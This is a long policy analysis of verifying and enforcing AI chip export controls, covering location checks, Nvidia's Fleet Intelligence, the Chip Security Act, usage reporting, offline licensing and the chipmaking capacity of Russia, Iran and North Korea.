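Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that people with physical access to a chip might be able to do this. They propose instead to identify each chip by a hardware fingerprint derived from its physical characteristics. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but telling apart a few chips in a laboratory is much easier than telling apart hundreds of thousands whose owners may be trying to defeat the test.

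The damage from a stolen key depends largely on how many others the thief can get. If he has to attack every chip separately, hiding a large cluster means repeating the work thousands of times. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill of that name, relies on this argument. It acknowledges that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but that hardware would need considerably more research. It still expects software checks to deter smuggling for large data centres. The argument would fail if a single flaw exposed the keys of a whole product line.

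IAPS adds that a central register of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for most actors other than states. This is reassuring about criminal smugglers but much less so about Iran, North Korea and Russia, which have government laboratories and can work on a chip for as long as they need.

Servers could also check one another. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida, who co-founded a company that sells chip security, describes a system in which each machine pings its neighbours. A machine moved away from the others would stop getting their replies, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. This would catch the theft of a few servers from a working cluster, but it would do little against a reseller who diverts an entire shipment before anyone switches it on.

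### What silence proves

A chip in Tehran with its key intact cannot pass a location check from Dubai, so its holder will probably disconnect it from the outside world. The chip can still train a model offline, because its holder can load the data from disks. Officials must then decide how to interpret the chip's failure to respond.

When a chip stops reporting, that does not by itself show where it is. It may be broken, switched off, in storage or in a secure building where computers are kept offline. A government may also keep its chips from reporting for reasons other than smuggling. After the April 2026 attack damaged the building that housed Iran's AI platform, Iranian officials could reasonably fear that chips reporting their location would help an attacker target them.

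A chip's failure to report is more suspicious when honest owners' chips rarely fail to report. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 chips and none of the 1,000 report. If 5 percent of the other 99,000 also fail to report, about 17 percent of the 5,950 silent chips are smuggled, which would justify a phone call to the owner. If regular reporting becomes a condition of sale and only 0.5 percent of honest owners' chips fail to report, the smuggled share rises to about 67 percent, enough to justify an inspection. The case for an inspection is stronger still when thousands of one buyer's chips stop reporting in the same week.

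Location verification can't disable a chip that stops reporting unless it is combined with offline licensing or a remote shutdown. On its own, it helps officials identify the chip's last known owner and refuse the next order. When the Indian company began sending servers to Russia, for example, a weekly check might have drawn attention to it after the first shipments, in time to stop the rest of the five-month trade. So the method mostly strengthens export controls and has little effect on chips already inside a hostile state.

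### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that estimates where a chip is by measuring the delay in its communications with Nvidia's servers. A company official described the tool in December 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. It uses the chip's confidential-computing functions, which protect data during processing and let the chip prove what software it runs. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips and was studying how to support two older generations.

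Nvidia is making the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026), Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use the tool, so that export officials can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes a narrower rule, under which Nvidia "will require" some specialised providers to use it, and gives no starting date. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery.

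Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This shows that the software runs on a large scale, but those GPUs are only about half a percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world. The figure also doesn't measure how the location check performs when a customer tries to cheat.

Fleet Intelligence depends heavily on the customer's cooperation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a report by the technology site TechCrunch that the tool does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself. A provider that wants more chips next year has a good reason to install it and show officials the results, unlike a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear.

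The same day, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. The new requirement could have exposed this diversion only if that customer counted as a cloud provider and someone had followed up when its chips failed to report from Malaysia.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check a condition of export. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and four members of the House of Representatives introduced a companion bill six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

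A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would give the commerce secretary one year to require that, before covered chips are exported or re-exported, they have a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification. The mechanism would have to use technology that was feasible when the bill became law. The bill would cover goods under 3A090, 4A090 and related numbers on the export list, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

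Under the bill, chipmakers would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted their products, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Infobae notes that the bill would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them disable it.

Whether the law works could depend on which verification method it requires. As drafted, the bill would accept facility inspections, company attestations or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Eastland describes the version under negotiation in December 2026 as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If the Commerce Department let companies comply with a signed statement, a dishonest reseller could simply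 sign a false one. A rule that required pings and a few inspections would be much harder to evade.

CSIS also finds that the draft it examined does not specify how officials would verify a location if someone compromised the protected part of the processor that holds the key, or what would happen to users who send false signals. These are the most important questions when the user is a hostile state.

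The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, says in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* that the vote was unanimous. In November the Trump administration had still not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times.

Eastland reports that negotiators then cleared it for the defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. It was not yet law on 4 December 2026. If it passes that month with the one-year deadline intact, chipmakers may not face the requirement until late 2027.

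### Can it be done?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

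Foster is one witness and wants the bill to pass, so his recollection would be weak evidence by itself. A second-hand account from former staff members also conflicts with it. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), repeating a report by the news site Semafor, says that Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology and would be easy to fool.

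Nvidia's own software is better evidence than either recollection. By the end of 2025 the company could estimate a chip's location from message delays, and a year later it was ready to make customers use the software. Google already tracked its own AI chips for security, according to two people with direct knowledge cited by Reuters (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, Bangkok Post). If the industry means that nobody can locate chips even when their owners cooperate, its claim is hard to defend.

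Calling the check "untested" is fair if it means that nobody has shown it to work against a capable government that has the chip in its own laboratory. But the bill's main targets are resellers and front companies, and a check that most of them could not beat would still be useful. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). That reply addresses whether tracking is needed, not whether it could prevent smuggling.

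Another objection, raised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that compulsory tracking could create new security weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that recent chips can already prove their identity and configuration to a remote computer, and that a software update would only add location. This answers the concern about hardware persuasively, since the check needs no new circuit. It addresses the data less fully, because a list of where a country's AI chips are would be valuable to spies, whoever kept it.

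Chip companies also fear losing sales. Industry executives say that mandatory tracking would discourage exports, and trade groups expect Chinese competitors to benefit, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as a back door for the United States, which Nvidia denies. Buyers who share that suspicion might prefer a Chinese chip. But IAPS argues that reliable checks could let governments drop some countrywide export bans, which would help sales. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many good chips China can offer.

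Even a location check that nobody could fool would not stop a hostile state from renting chips in another country. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes verifying where a chip is from verifying who is using it and for what. If a Russian front company rents a cluster in Malaysia, every chip in it will correctly report that it is in Malaysia.

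## Chips that report what they are used for

Chip-based reporting could help expose the Russian front company in Malaysia, which no location check would reveal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a mechanism in AI chips, or in nearby hardware such as network cards, that automatically detects and signals uses that break agreed limits. These limits might cap the number of chips working together or prohibit certain operations.

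Wasil and colleagues would put the reporting mechanism in the firmware, the low-level software that the maker installs on a device, and in the drivers, the programs that connect the chip to the operating system. Chipmakers usually write both, so few outsiders know how to edit them. Ordinary software would work poorly because any competent developer can replace it with a version that does not report.

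### What a chip can measure

A chip can count its arithmetic operations or, more simply, its clock cycles, the regular ticks that synchronize its circuits. It can also measure its power draw and how much data moves to and from its memory and over its links to other chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that many of today's GPUs already track several of these quantities.

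Together, these measurements can help identify the training of a large model. Training keeps thousands of chips near full speed for weeks, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns as they share the work. Few other uses of computers look like this. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from outside measures such as power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it. The state could, for example, run pointless calculations alongside the real ones to blur the pattern.

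None of these measurements shows what a model is for. A drug company may train a model to predict which molecules are poisonous so that it can discard them, and a weapons laboratory could train the same model on the same data to find poisons. Both runs would use the same operations, memory traffic and power, because they differ only in what people do with the finished model.

O'Gara and colleagues hope that chips could one day prove facts about training data without revealing the data, such as that it contains nothing on building weapons. Such proofs would come closer to showing the purpose of the training, but how to produce them is still a research problem. They also would not distinguish a drug company from a weapons laboratory if the two used identical data.

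### From measurement to alert

Suppose the front company in Malaysia rents 8,000 H100s and the rules require a report on any training run above 10^25 operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as assumed earlier, the cluster passes that threshold after about 36 days.

No single chip can detect this, because each has done only about 1.25 × 10^21 operations by then. A program has to add up the counts from all the chips that worked on the same job and then classify the job. Steady full-speed work and regular exchanges among thousands of chips would suggest training, whereas thousands of customers using a chatbot would produce a more uneven pattern.

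The chips sign their counts with secret keys, as in a location check, and number each report so that the holder cannot pass off an old, harmless one as new. The signed report goes to the regulator over the data centre's own network.

Finally, an analyst has to read the report. She can use it to decide whom to question, but most of the work of enforcement comes after that. For example, she may learn that a customer in Malaysia has probably trained a large model, but not what the model does or who owns the company. She then has to ask the provider who the customer is, ask the customer for an explanation and decide whether to believe it.

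An adversary can interfere before a report reaches its recipient. O'Gara and colleagues describe false meter readings, disguised workloads and jobs split among several data centres. If a company divided a run of 10^26 operations evenly among eleven providers, each share would fall below the reporting threshold. Splitting slows training because the sites must exchange data over long distances, but developers are getting better at training this way.

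### Why most alerts would be false

Almost all large computing jobs are legitimate, which makes even a good test unreliable. Imagine a system that monitors 1,000,000 jobs, of which 10 are forbidden. It detects 90 percent of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the permitted ones:

True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,100 is genuine. In general, if *p* is the share of jobs that are forbidden, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

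share of alerts that are genuine = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Better detection barely helps, because a system that caught all ten forbidden jobs would still produce 10,000 false alerts. For half the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000, which is very hard to achieve when the other side is trying to defeat the test.

Fewer jobs are easier to monitor. If a size threshold reduced the total from 1,000,000 to 1,000 and all ten forbidden jobs were among them, the same test would produce 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones. An agency could investigate 19 cases properly. This is a strong reason to confine use reports to very large runs, although a cheat who knows the published threshold could split a run into pieces that fall below it.

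False alerts can also damage an agreement. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, notes that a technical mismatch can result from cheating, a stray particle flipping a bit or a software error, and that the mismatch alone does not show which. He wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate anomalies, and cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. A state that never signed an agreement has no such procedure, so outside governments would have to interpret an alert from Iran or Russia largely by themselves.

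### Use reports and the mining limiter

Fleet Intelligence, the Nvidia software that also estimates location, is the closest product on the market to a use report. It collects data on power, temperature, memory bandwidth, the links between chips and how busy each chip is. Much of what a use report would need is therefore already available from the more than 100,000 GPUs it covers. But the software is designed for maintenance. It helps owners find faults and idle machines, and does not assess whether a job is permitted.

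Fleet Intelligence uses remote attestation, in which a chip signs a record of its own identity and configuration so that a distant computer can check them. According to Nvidia's description from May 2026, this works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on older Hopper chips, which include the H100. Attestation can reveal that someone has altered a chip's firmware, but the usage figures pass through a program on the customer's own computer, where tampering is easier. Nvidia now requires foreign cloud providers to use the tool but has not disclosed any penalty for those that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

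In 2021 Nvidia also sold graphics cards whose firmware and drivers detected when someone was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed the card down. It wanted to keep the cards available for people who play video games. Wasil and colleagues consider this the closest precedent for reporting built into firmware, though the cards only slowed mining and did not report it.

Miners defeated Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining. This is a discouraging precedent, because Ethereum mining was one fixed calculation, far easier to recognise than AI training, which developers change constantly. The miners also had far fewer resources than a government. However, Nvidia was trying to manage the supply of a consumer product and probably spent much less on security than a state-backed scheme would.

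### Limits on connecting chips

A different approach is to make chips unable to take part in a large training run. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything outside.

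In a common form of training, groups of chips share a correction for every parameter, a number that training adjusts, after each step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, that is 200 gigabytes. Sending text to customers takes far less data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that each token, a word or part of a word, is sent with about 200 bytes of packaging, so even 100,000 tokens a second need only about 20 megabytes a second. Over a link of that capacity, one 200-gigabyte exchange would take nearly three hours, and training needs many thousands of exchanges. A group of 128 H100 chips working alone would need about 60 years for a training run of 10^26 operations.

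O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to enforce such a limit. The maker could lock a fixed set of chips together, though replacing a broken chip would then be awkward. Alternatively, each chip could check the identity of every chip it exchanges data with and stay within a cap that a regulator could raise or lower.

Some of the parts needed for the cap already exist. The H100 can encrypt the data it exchanges with its host computer, and similar encryption on the links between chips would let whoever holds the keys decide which chips can work together. The cap is still a proposal, and nobody has established that a regulator could adjust it remotely without creating a security vulnerability.

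The limit also has a weakness that the other designs mostly lack. An attacker may need to break only a few chips and use them as bridges between groups, since each group only has to pass on its averaged corrections. Developers also have commercial reasons to want to train over slow connections, and if they cut the data exchanged a hundredfold, the three-hour exchange would take less than two minutes.

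### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. The licence is a small file that the owner can carry to the chip, so the chip never has to be online. It is separate from an export licence.

O'Gara and colleagues summarise a licensing design by the researcher James Petrie. The issuer signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot change. The owner therefore cannot forge a licence. Each licence names the one chip it works on, and has a higher number than the one before so that the owner cannot use it twice. A meter in the chip, probably counting clock cycles, deducts the work done from the licence's allowance.

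The size of the allowance determines how much a diverted chip can do before it stops. Russia may have received nearly 9,000 AI chips through India. If each had arrived with a new licence for 30 days of full-speed work, the chips could have done about 9 × 10^24 operations in total, or 9 percent of a run of 10^26. Weekly licences would have reduced this to about 2 percent. But shorter licences are riskier for honest owners, whose data centres would stop sooner if a renewal came late.

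Licensing would also fail if the issuer believed the Malaysian front company's paperwork and kept renewing its licences. The issuer could reduce this risk by requiring a new location check and evidence of who is using the chips before every renewal.

Companies already use parts of this design. Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers, prevents a machine from starting if its firmware lacks a valid signature. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions in Intel chips. Both show that licensing can work on a commercial scale, but neither has to withstand years of attacks by a government laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues call research on licences for AI chips "nascent".

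In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wanted chips to start only if they had the proper export licence, which would be much harder to build than a location check, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In November 2026 he announced that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, Infobae reports. The Chip Security Act goes less far. It would have officials study ways to verify a chip's workload, slow the chip down or disable it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

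Foster's bill has a better chance than it would have had a year earlier, because his party won control of both chambers of Congress in November, according to Hindustan Times. It would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The bill's value for enforcement would depend heavily on how long a licence lasts, since a licence that never expired would keep working after someone smuggled the chip.

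### Records for inspectors to check later

In another design, inspectors attach devices called network taps to a data centre's cables instead of relying on the chips. Each tap computes a hash of the data passing through it. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically work out the original data from it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.

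Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the owner must produce the matching data in a secure facility. Computers there can rerun the work and disclose only whether it followed the rules. The hashes are commitments that fix the record in advance, so the owner cannot invent a harmless one afterwards. Cankaya prefers this to a simple count of operations, which would not show, for example, whether a data centre was running only approved models.

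Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have specified a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. An owner might hide the results of secret work in permitted traffic, for instance in the timing of messages or in little-used parts of their headers. The gateway would therefore change the timing and overwrite those parts with random numbers that both sides generate jointly. The owner could use a splitter, a passive component that divides the light in an optical fibre, to monitor the line carrying the hashes and confirm that no secrets leave with them.

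This gateway exists only as a design. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to get results out of the data centre, but it would not directly stop secret work inside. Rerunning AI computations exactly, which is a separate task, is still difficult.

Inspectors would not have to check every job, because a data centre can show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a violation, as Scher and Thiergart explain. A site with 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million. Inspectors could rule out such a run at that site by verifying just over 60 percent of the hours. To rule out a run of 10^25 operations, they would have to verify about 96 percent.

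### A state that holds the chips

Iran, North Korea or Russia could keep the chips in its own buildings, control every cable and refuse all inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues call this an openly adversarial setting, in which the attacker will spend heavily and doesn't mind if others find out.

| Design | The state cuts the connection | The state defeats the chip's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Use reports | No report arrives | Reports may be false |
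| Limits on connecting chips | The limit still applies | Larger clusters become possible |
| Offline licensing | The chip stops when its licence runs out | The chip runs without a licence |
| Recorded commitments | No new records arrive | No effect, because the taps are outside the chip |

Chips stop reporting their use as soon as the state unplugs a cable, and a missing report by itself proves little. Recorded commitments fail even earlier, because nobody can install the taps they require. Cankaya treats physical guarding of the site as a precondition for his system.

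His case for checking only a sample also depends on the state's fear of being caught. Cheating does not pay when

*q* × *C* > *G*

where *q* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the gain from cheating. A country that has signed an agreement may lose trade and access to chips, so *C* is large. North Korea is already under sanctions that cover nearly everything it could lose, which makes *C* small. Even certain detection may then fail to deter it.

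A licence that expires works without any report from the chip. If the issuer stops renewing the licence, the chip slows down or stops wherever it is, and the state has to defeat the hardware to get it working again. A limit on connections between chips also works without sending any message out of the country, although it allows small jobs to continue.

The delay this causes depends on whether the state has to attack each chip separately. If engineers needed two working days per chip and ruined one chip in three, a team of 100 would take 180 working days to get through 9,000 chips and end up with 6,000. But if they found a flaw that let them unlock every chip with the same software, the licences might delay them by only a few days. It is hard to say in advance which is more likely, but the history of the mining limiter is a reason not to count on each chip having to be attacked separately.

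Makers can add defences, such as an enclosure that disables the chip when someone opens it. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms from such enclosures could disrupt training for honest owners with clusters of thousands of chips.

### Chips already sold

These functions work only on chips that have them. A run of 10^26 operations could be finished in under five months with 20,000 H100s, which are only about 0.1 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

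O'Gara and colleagues warn that this stock grows while the new functions are being developed. If every new AI chip required a licence from the start of 2029 and chips stayed useful for five years, the last unlicensed ones would remain useful until the end of 2033. Chips that a state made in its own plants would escape the requirement indefinitely.

Engineers might be able to add reporting functions to older chips. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that would sit next to an AI chip, monitor its memory or connections, and destroy the chip if someone tampered with the enclosure. In 2024 they estimated that one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. This could work in Malaysia, where an owner may accept it in return for more chips. It can't be fitted to chips already in Tehran, because the owner would have to let an installer into the building.

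### The dispute over remote shutdown

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The company argued that these features would give hackers a way into the chip.

Licensing answers part of this objection. A kill switch must receive a command, so anyone who can forge the command can stop the chip. An offline licence needs no open channel, and the maker can publish exactly how the check works. But the signing key would be an attractive target, because a thief could use it to license every smuggled chip. An attack that disabled the issuer could also stop honest customers' chips around the world.

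A licence that a foreign government can refuse to renew affects the buyer much as a kill switch would. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a shutdown could endanger lives if hospitals or critical infrastructure relied on the chips and had no backup. Slowing the chips instead of stopping them, or giving such users a long reserve of licensed time, could reduce that danger, but a smuggler posing as a hospital would also benefit from either measure.

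The Center's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while leaving the government a way to listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while making the government's access useless. The chip never caught on. The Center instead describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access. The flaw Blaze found is more worrying for chip licensing, because the people holding the device could defeat the control built into it.

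Governments that buy American chips may object that their data centres would run only with Washington's permission. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that several parties could issue licences together. If refusing a renewal required three of five governments to agree, a quarrel with the United States alone would not shut down a buyer's data centre. The same rule would slow enforcement whenever the suspected state had allies among the five.

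Some buyers will probably accept monitoring if it gets them chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that American companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. An executive at an American reseller with Malaysian customers told him that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool, if that helped to win approval. This is one company's view, and buyers would be much less willing to accept a function that could stop the chips.

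China is the most distrustful large customer, as its regulator's questions about back doors showed. Nvidia has denied that any exist and has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' machines, so that customers can see what data it collects.

Customers can inspect that program much more thoroughly than they can inspect the chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who hides functions in a chip during its design or manufacture. Beijing therefore has no reliable way to confirm Nvidia's denial, and an American law requiring licences would make the denial untrue.

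## What Iran, North Korea and Russia can make themselves

A state that made AI chips in its own plants would escape both export controls and the functions built into foreign chips. Iran, North Korea and Russia are far from doing this. Russia makes simple chips in volume, Iran may recently have received some Chinese chipmaking tools, and outsiders know almost nothing about what North Korea can make.

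### How a factory makes a chip

Engineers first design the circuit with specialised software, most of it from American companies. An AI chip's design specifies tens of billions of transistors (the tiny switches that do the arithmetic) and the wires between them. A specialist workshop then copies the design onto masks, which are plates that work like stencils for light.

The fab builds up the chip on a wafer, one layer at a time. Each layer takes three main steps:

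1. **Deposition.** A machine coats the wafer with a thin film, for example of metal or an insulator.
2. **Lithography.** Another machine adds photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine uses light to transfer the pattern from the mask to it.
3. **Etching.** A reactive gas removes the film wherever the photoresist no longer protects it.

An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, with cleaning, measurement and other treatments in between. The whole process has more than a thousand steps and takes about three months. Workers then test the chips with fine probes, cut up the wafer and package the chips that work. An AI chip's package also holds high-bandwidth memory, so a state that learned to make processors would still have to make or import the memory.

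Lithography is the hardest step to reproduce. Immersion machines, the best of the older DUV type, focus light through a layer of very pure water. They can make chips down to the 7 nm node by multipatterning, or printing one dense layer in several passes. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion machines. Its EUV machines print finer patterns in fewer passes. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

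### Why owning the machines is not enough

A chip-making process's yield is the share of its chips that work. If a process has 1,000 steps and a chip survives each one 99.9 percent of the time, the yield is only 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If a chip survives each step 99.99 percent of the time, the yield is about 90 percent. Engineers achieve that improvement through many small adjustments to temperatures, gas flows and timings, which they learn by running wafers and studying the failures.

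Large chips have the lowest yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall on the wafer at random, with *D* of them per square centimetre, a chip of area *A* works with probability

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor covers about 1.4 cm², and an H100 AI chip about 8.1 cm². With half a defect per square centimetre, about 50 percent of the phone chips would work but fewer than 2 percent of the H100-sized ones, so a plant that is good enough for phones can be nearly useless for AI chips. If engineers reduced the defect rate to 0.1 per square centimetre, the yields would be 87 and 44 percent. Designers reduce the losses by switching off faulty parts of a chip or joining several smaller chips in one package, so real yields are higher than these estimates.

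Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads. The AI Futures Project recounts that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, became a serious competitor after Liang Mong Song, a veteran of TSMC and Samsung, joined and brought engineers with him. People working on China's EUV project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. A state that bought or stole every machine it needed would still have to find engineers with this kind of experience.

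### Russia

Russia has the most developed chip industry of the three. Its two main chipmakers, Mikron and Angstrem, are both in Zelenograd, near Moscow. Mikron makes chips at 180 to 90 nm for transport cards, internet-connected devices and a few general-purpose processors, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past*, which repeats a 2024 report in The Moscow Times. Angstrem's processes range from 250 to 90 nm, according to Shilov's *Russia develops its first chipmaking tool*.

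Those plants must rely on foreign lithography machines, because the first Russian one can only print 350 nm chips, a node Intel used for Pentium processors in 1995. *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production*, from www1.ru, reports that the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center has begun selling the machine and plans to produce a 130 nm model from 2027. Even if the new model arrives on time, it will be less precise than the machines Mikron uses to make 90 nm chips. It would mainly help keep older production lines running if Russia could no longer get foreign machines or spare parts.

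Russia's targets for better chips have slipped repeatedly. In 2011 Mikron agreed with the French-Italian company STMicroelectronics to make 65 nm chips, but the cooperation stopped in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea and came under sanctions. In 2023 the government announced plans to produce 28 nm chips by 2027 and 14 nm chips by 2030. By 2024, however, it had given Mikron until 2028 to start mass production at 65 nm, which the leading companies had achieved by 2007. Russia will therefore almost certainly miss its 2027 target for 28 nm chips.

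The Russian Academy of Sciences has a much bolder plan for EUV machines, which Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* sets out in three stages:

| Period | Chips the machine could print | Wafers an hour | Exposure field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 40 nm | More than 5 | Up to 3 × 3 mm |
| 2029–2032 | 28 nm, possibly 14 nm | More than 50 | 26 × 0.5 mm |
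| 2033–2036 | Below 10 nm | More than 100 | Up to 26 × 2 mm |

Russia's planned EUV lithography machines would use 11.2 nm light produced from xenon, whereas ASML's use 13.5 nm light produced from tin droplets. Xenon leaves less debris, which should make the machines easier to maintain. But ASML tried xenon before it switched to tin, and the unusual wavelength requires new mirrors, light sources and photoresists. According to Lee and Kuo, in *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development*, there is no evidence that Russia can mass-produce the mirrors or a powerful enough light source.

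The first machine would be useful mainly for research. Running nonstop at five wafers an hour, it could make 3,600 passes a month, enough for 90 finished wafers if each needed 40 passes. Each layer of a chip the size of an H100 would need about 90 separate exposures, joined without errors. The later stages deserve little confidence, because the industry, with far better suppliers, took 23 years to get from its first joint EUV programme to 5 nm production.

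Shilov adds that Russia lacks chip designers, modern design software, suitable materials and licences for advanced processor designs. He probably overstates the shortage of designers, because Russian companies designed the Elbrus and Baikal processors, which TSMC manufactured until the 2022 sanctions. No Russian factory has been able to make the same chips since then.

### Iran and the claim about SMIC

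In March 2026 two senior Trump administration officials, speaking anonymously, said that SMIC had been sending chipmaking tools to Iran's military (Reuters, *US officials say China's SMIC sent chip tools to Iran*, 2026). They said the deliveries had begun about a year earlier. One of them saw "no reason to believe that any of this has stopped" and said the cooperation "almost certainly included technical training on SMIC's semiconductor technology".

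The claim leaves out most of the details that would matter for AI. Reuters does not give the number of tools, their type or their process node, so "chipmaking tools" might mean a lithography machine, a furnace or a tester. One official said only that Iran's "military industrial complex" had received them and that they could be used for any electronics that need chips. The officials did not say whether the tools were American. If they were, the shipments probably violated US sanctions. It was also unclear whether the tools had played any part in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran that February.

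SMIC makes chips rather than tools, so it would presumably have passed on machines it had bought. They were probably old, because SMIC has too few advanced machines for its own needs. Such tools could help Iran make simple controllers for weapons but would be of little use for making AI chips. The training might matter more in the long run, although the official's words "almost certainly" suggest that it was an inference.

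China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that he was "not familiar with the situation" and then that such reports had all turned out to be false, according to Dawn's *China blasts 'false' news after report says chipmaker supplying Iran* (2026). He did not elaborate or specifically deny this report. SMIC did not respond to Reuters or AFP, though it has denied having ties to China's own military industry.

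No public confirmation seems to have followed. *Enabling Iran* (2026), a timeline kept by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, repeats the report in its March entry and has no further entry on SMIC through the end of August. It does list American sanctions on other Chinese and Hong Kong firms, including a network that the US Treasury accused of helping Iran obtain nuclear and missile technology. Help with chipmaking would fit that pattern, so the claim is plausible. But the two officials served a government that was fighting Iran and trying to hold back China's chip industry, which gave them a reason to publicise the story.

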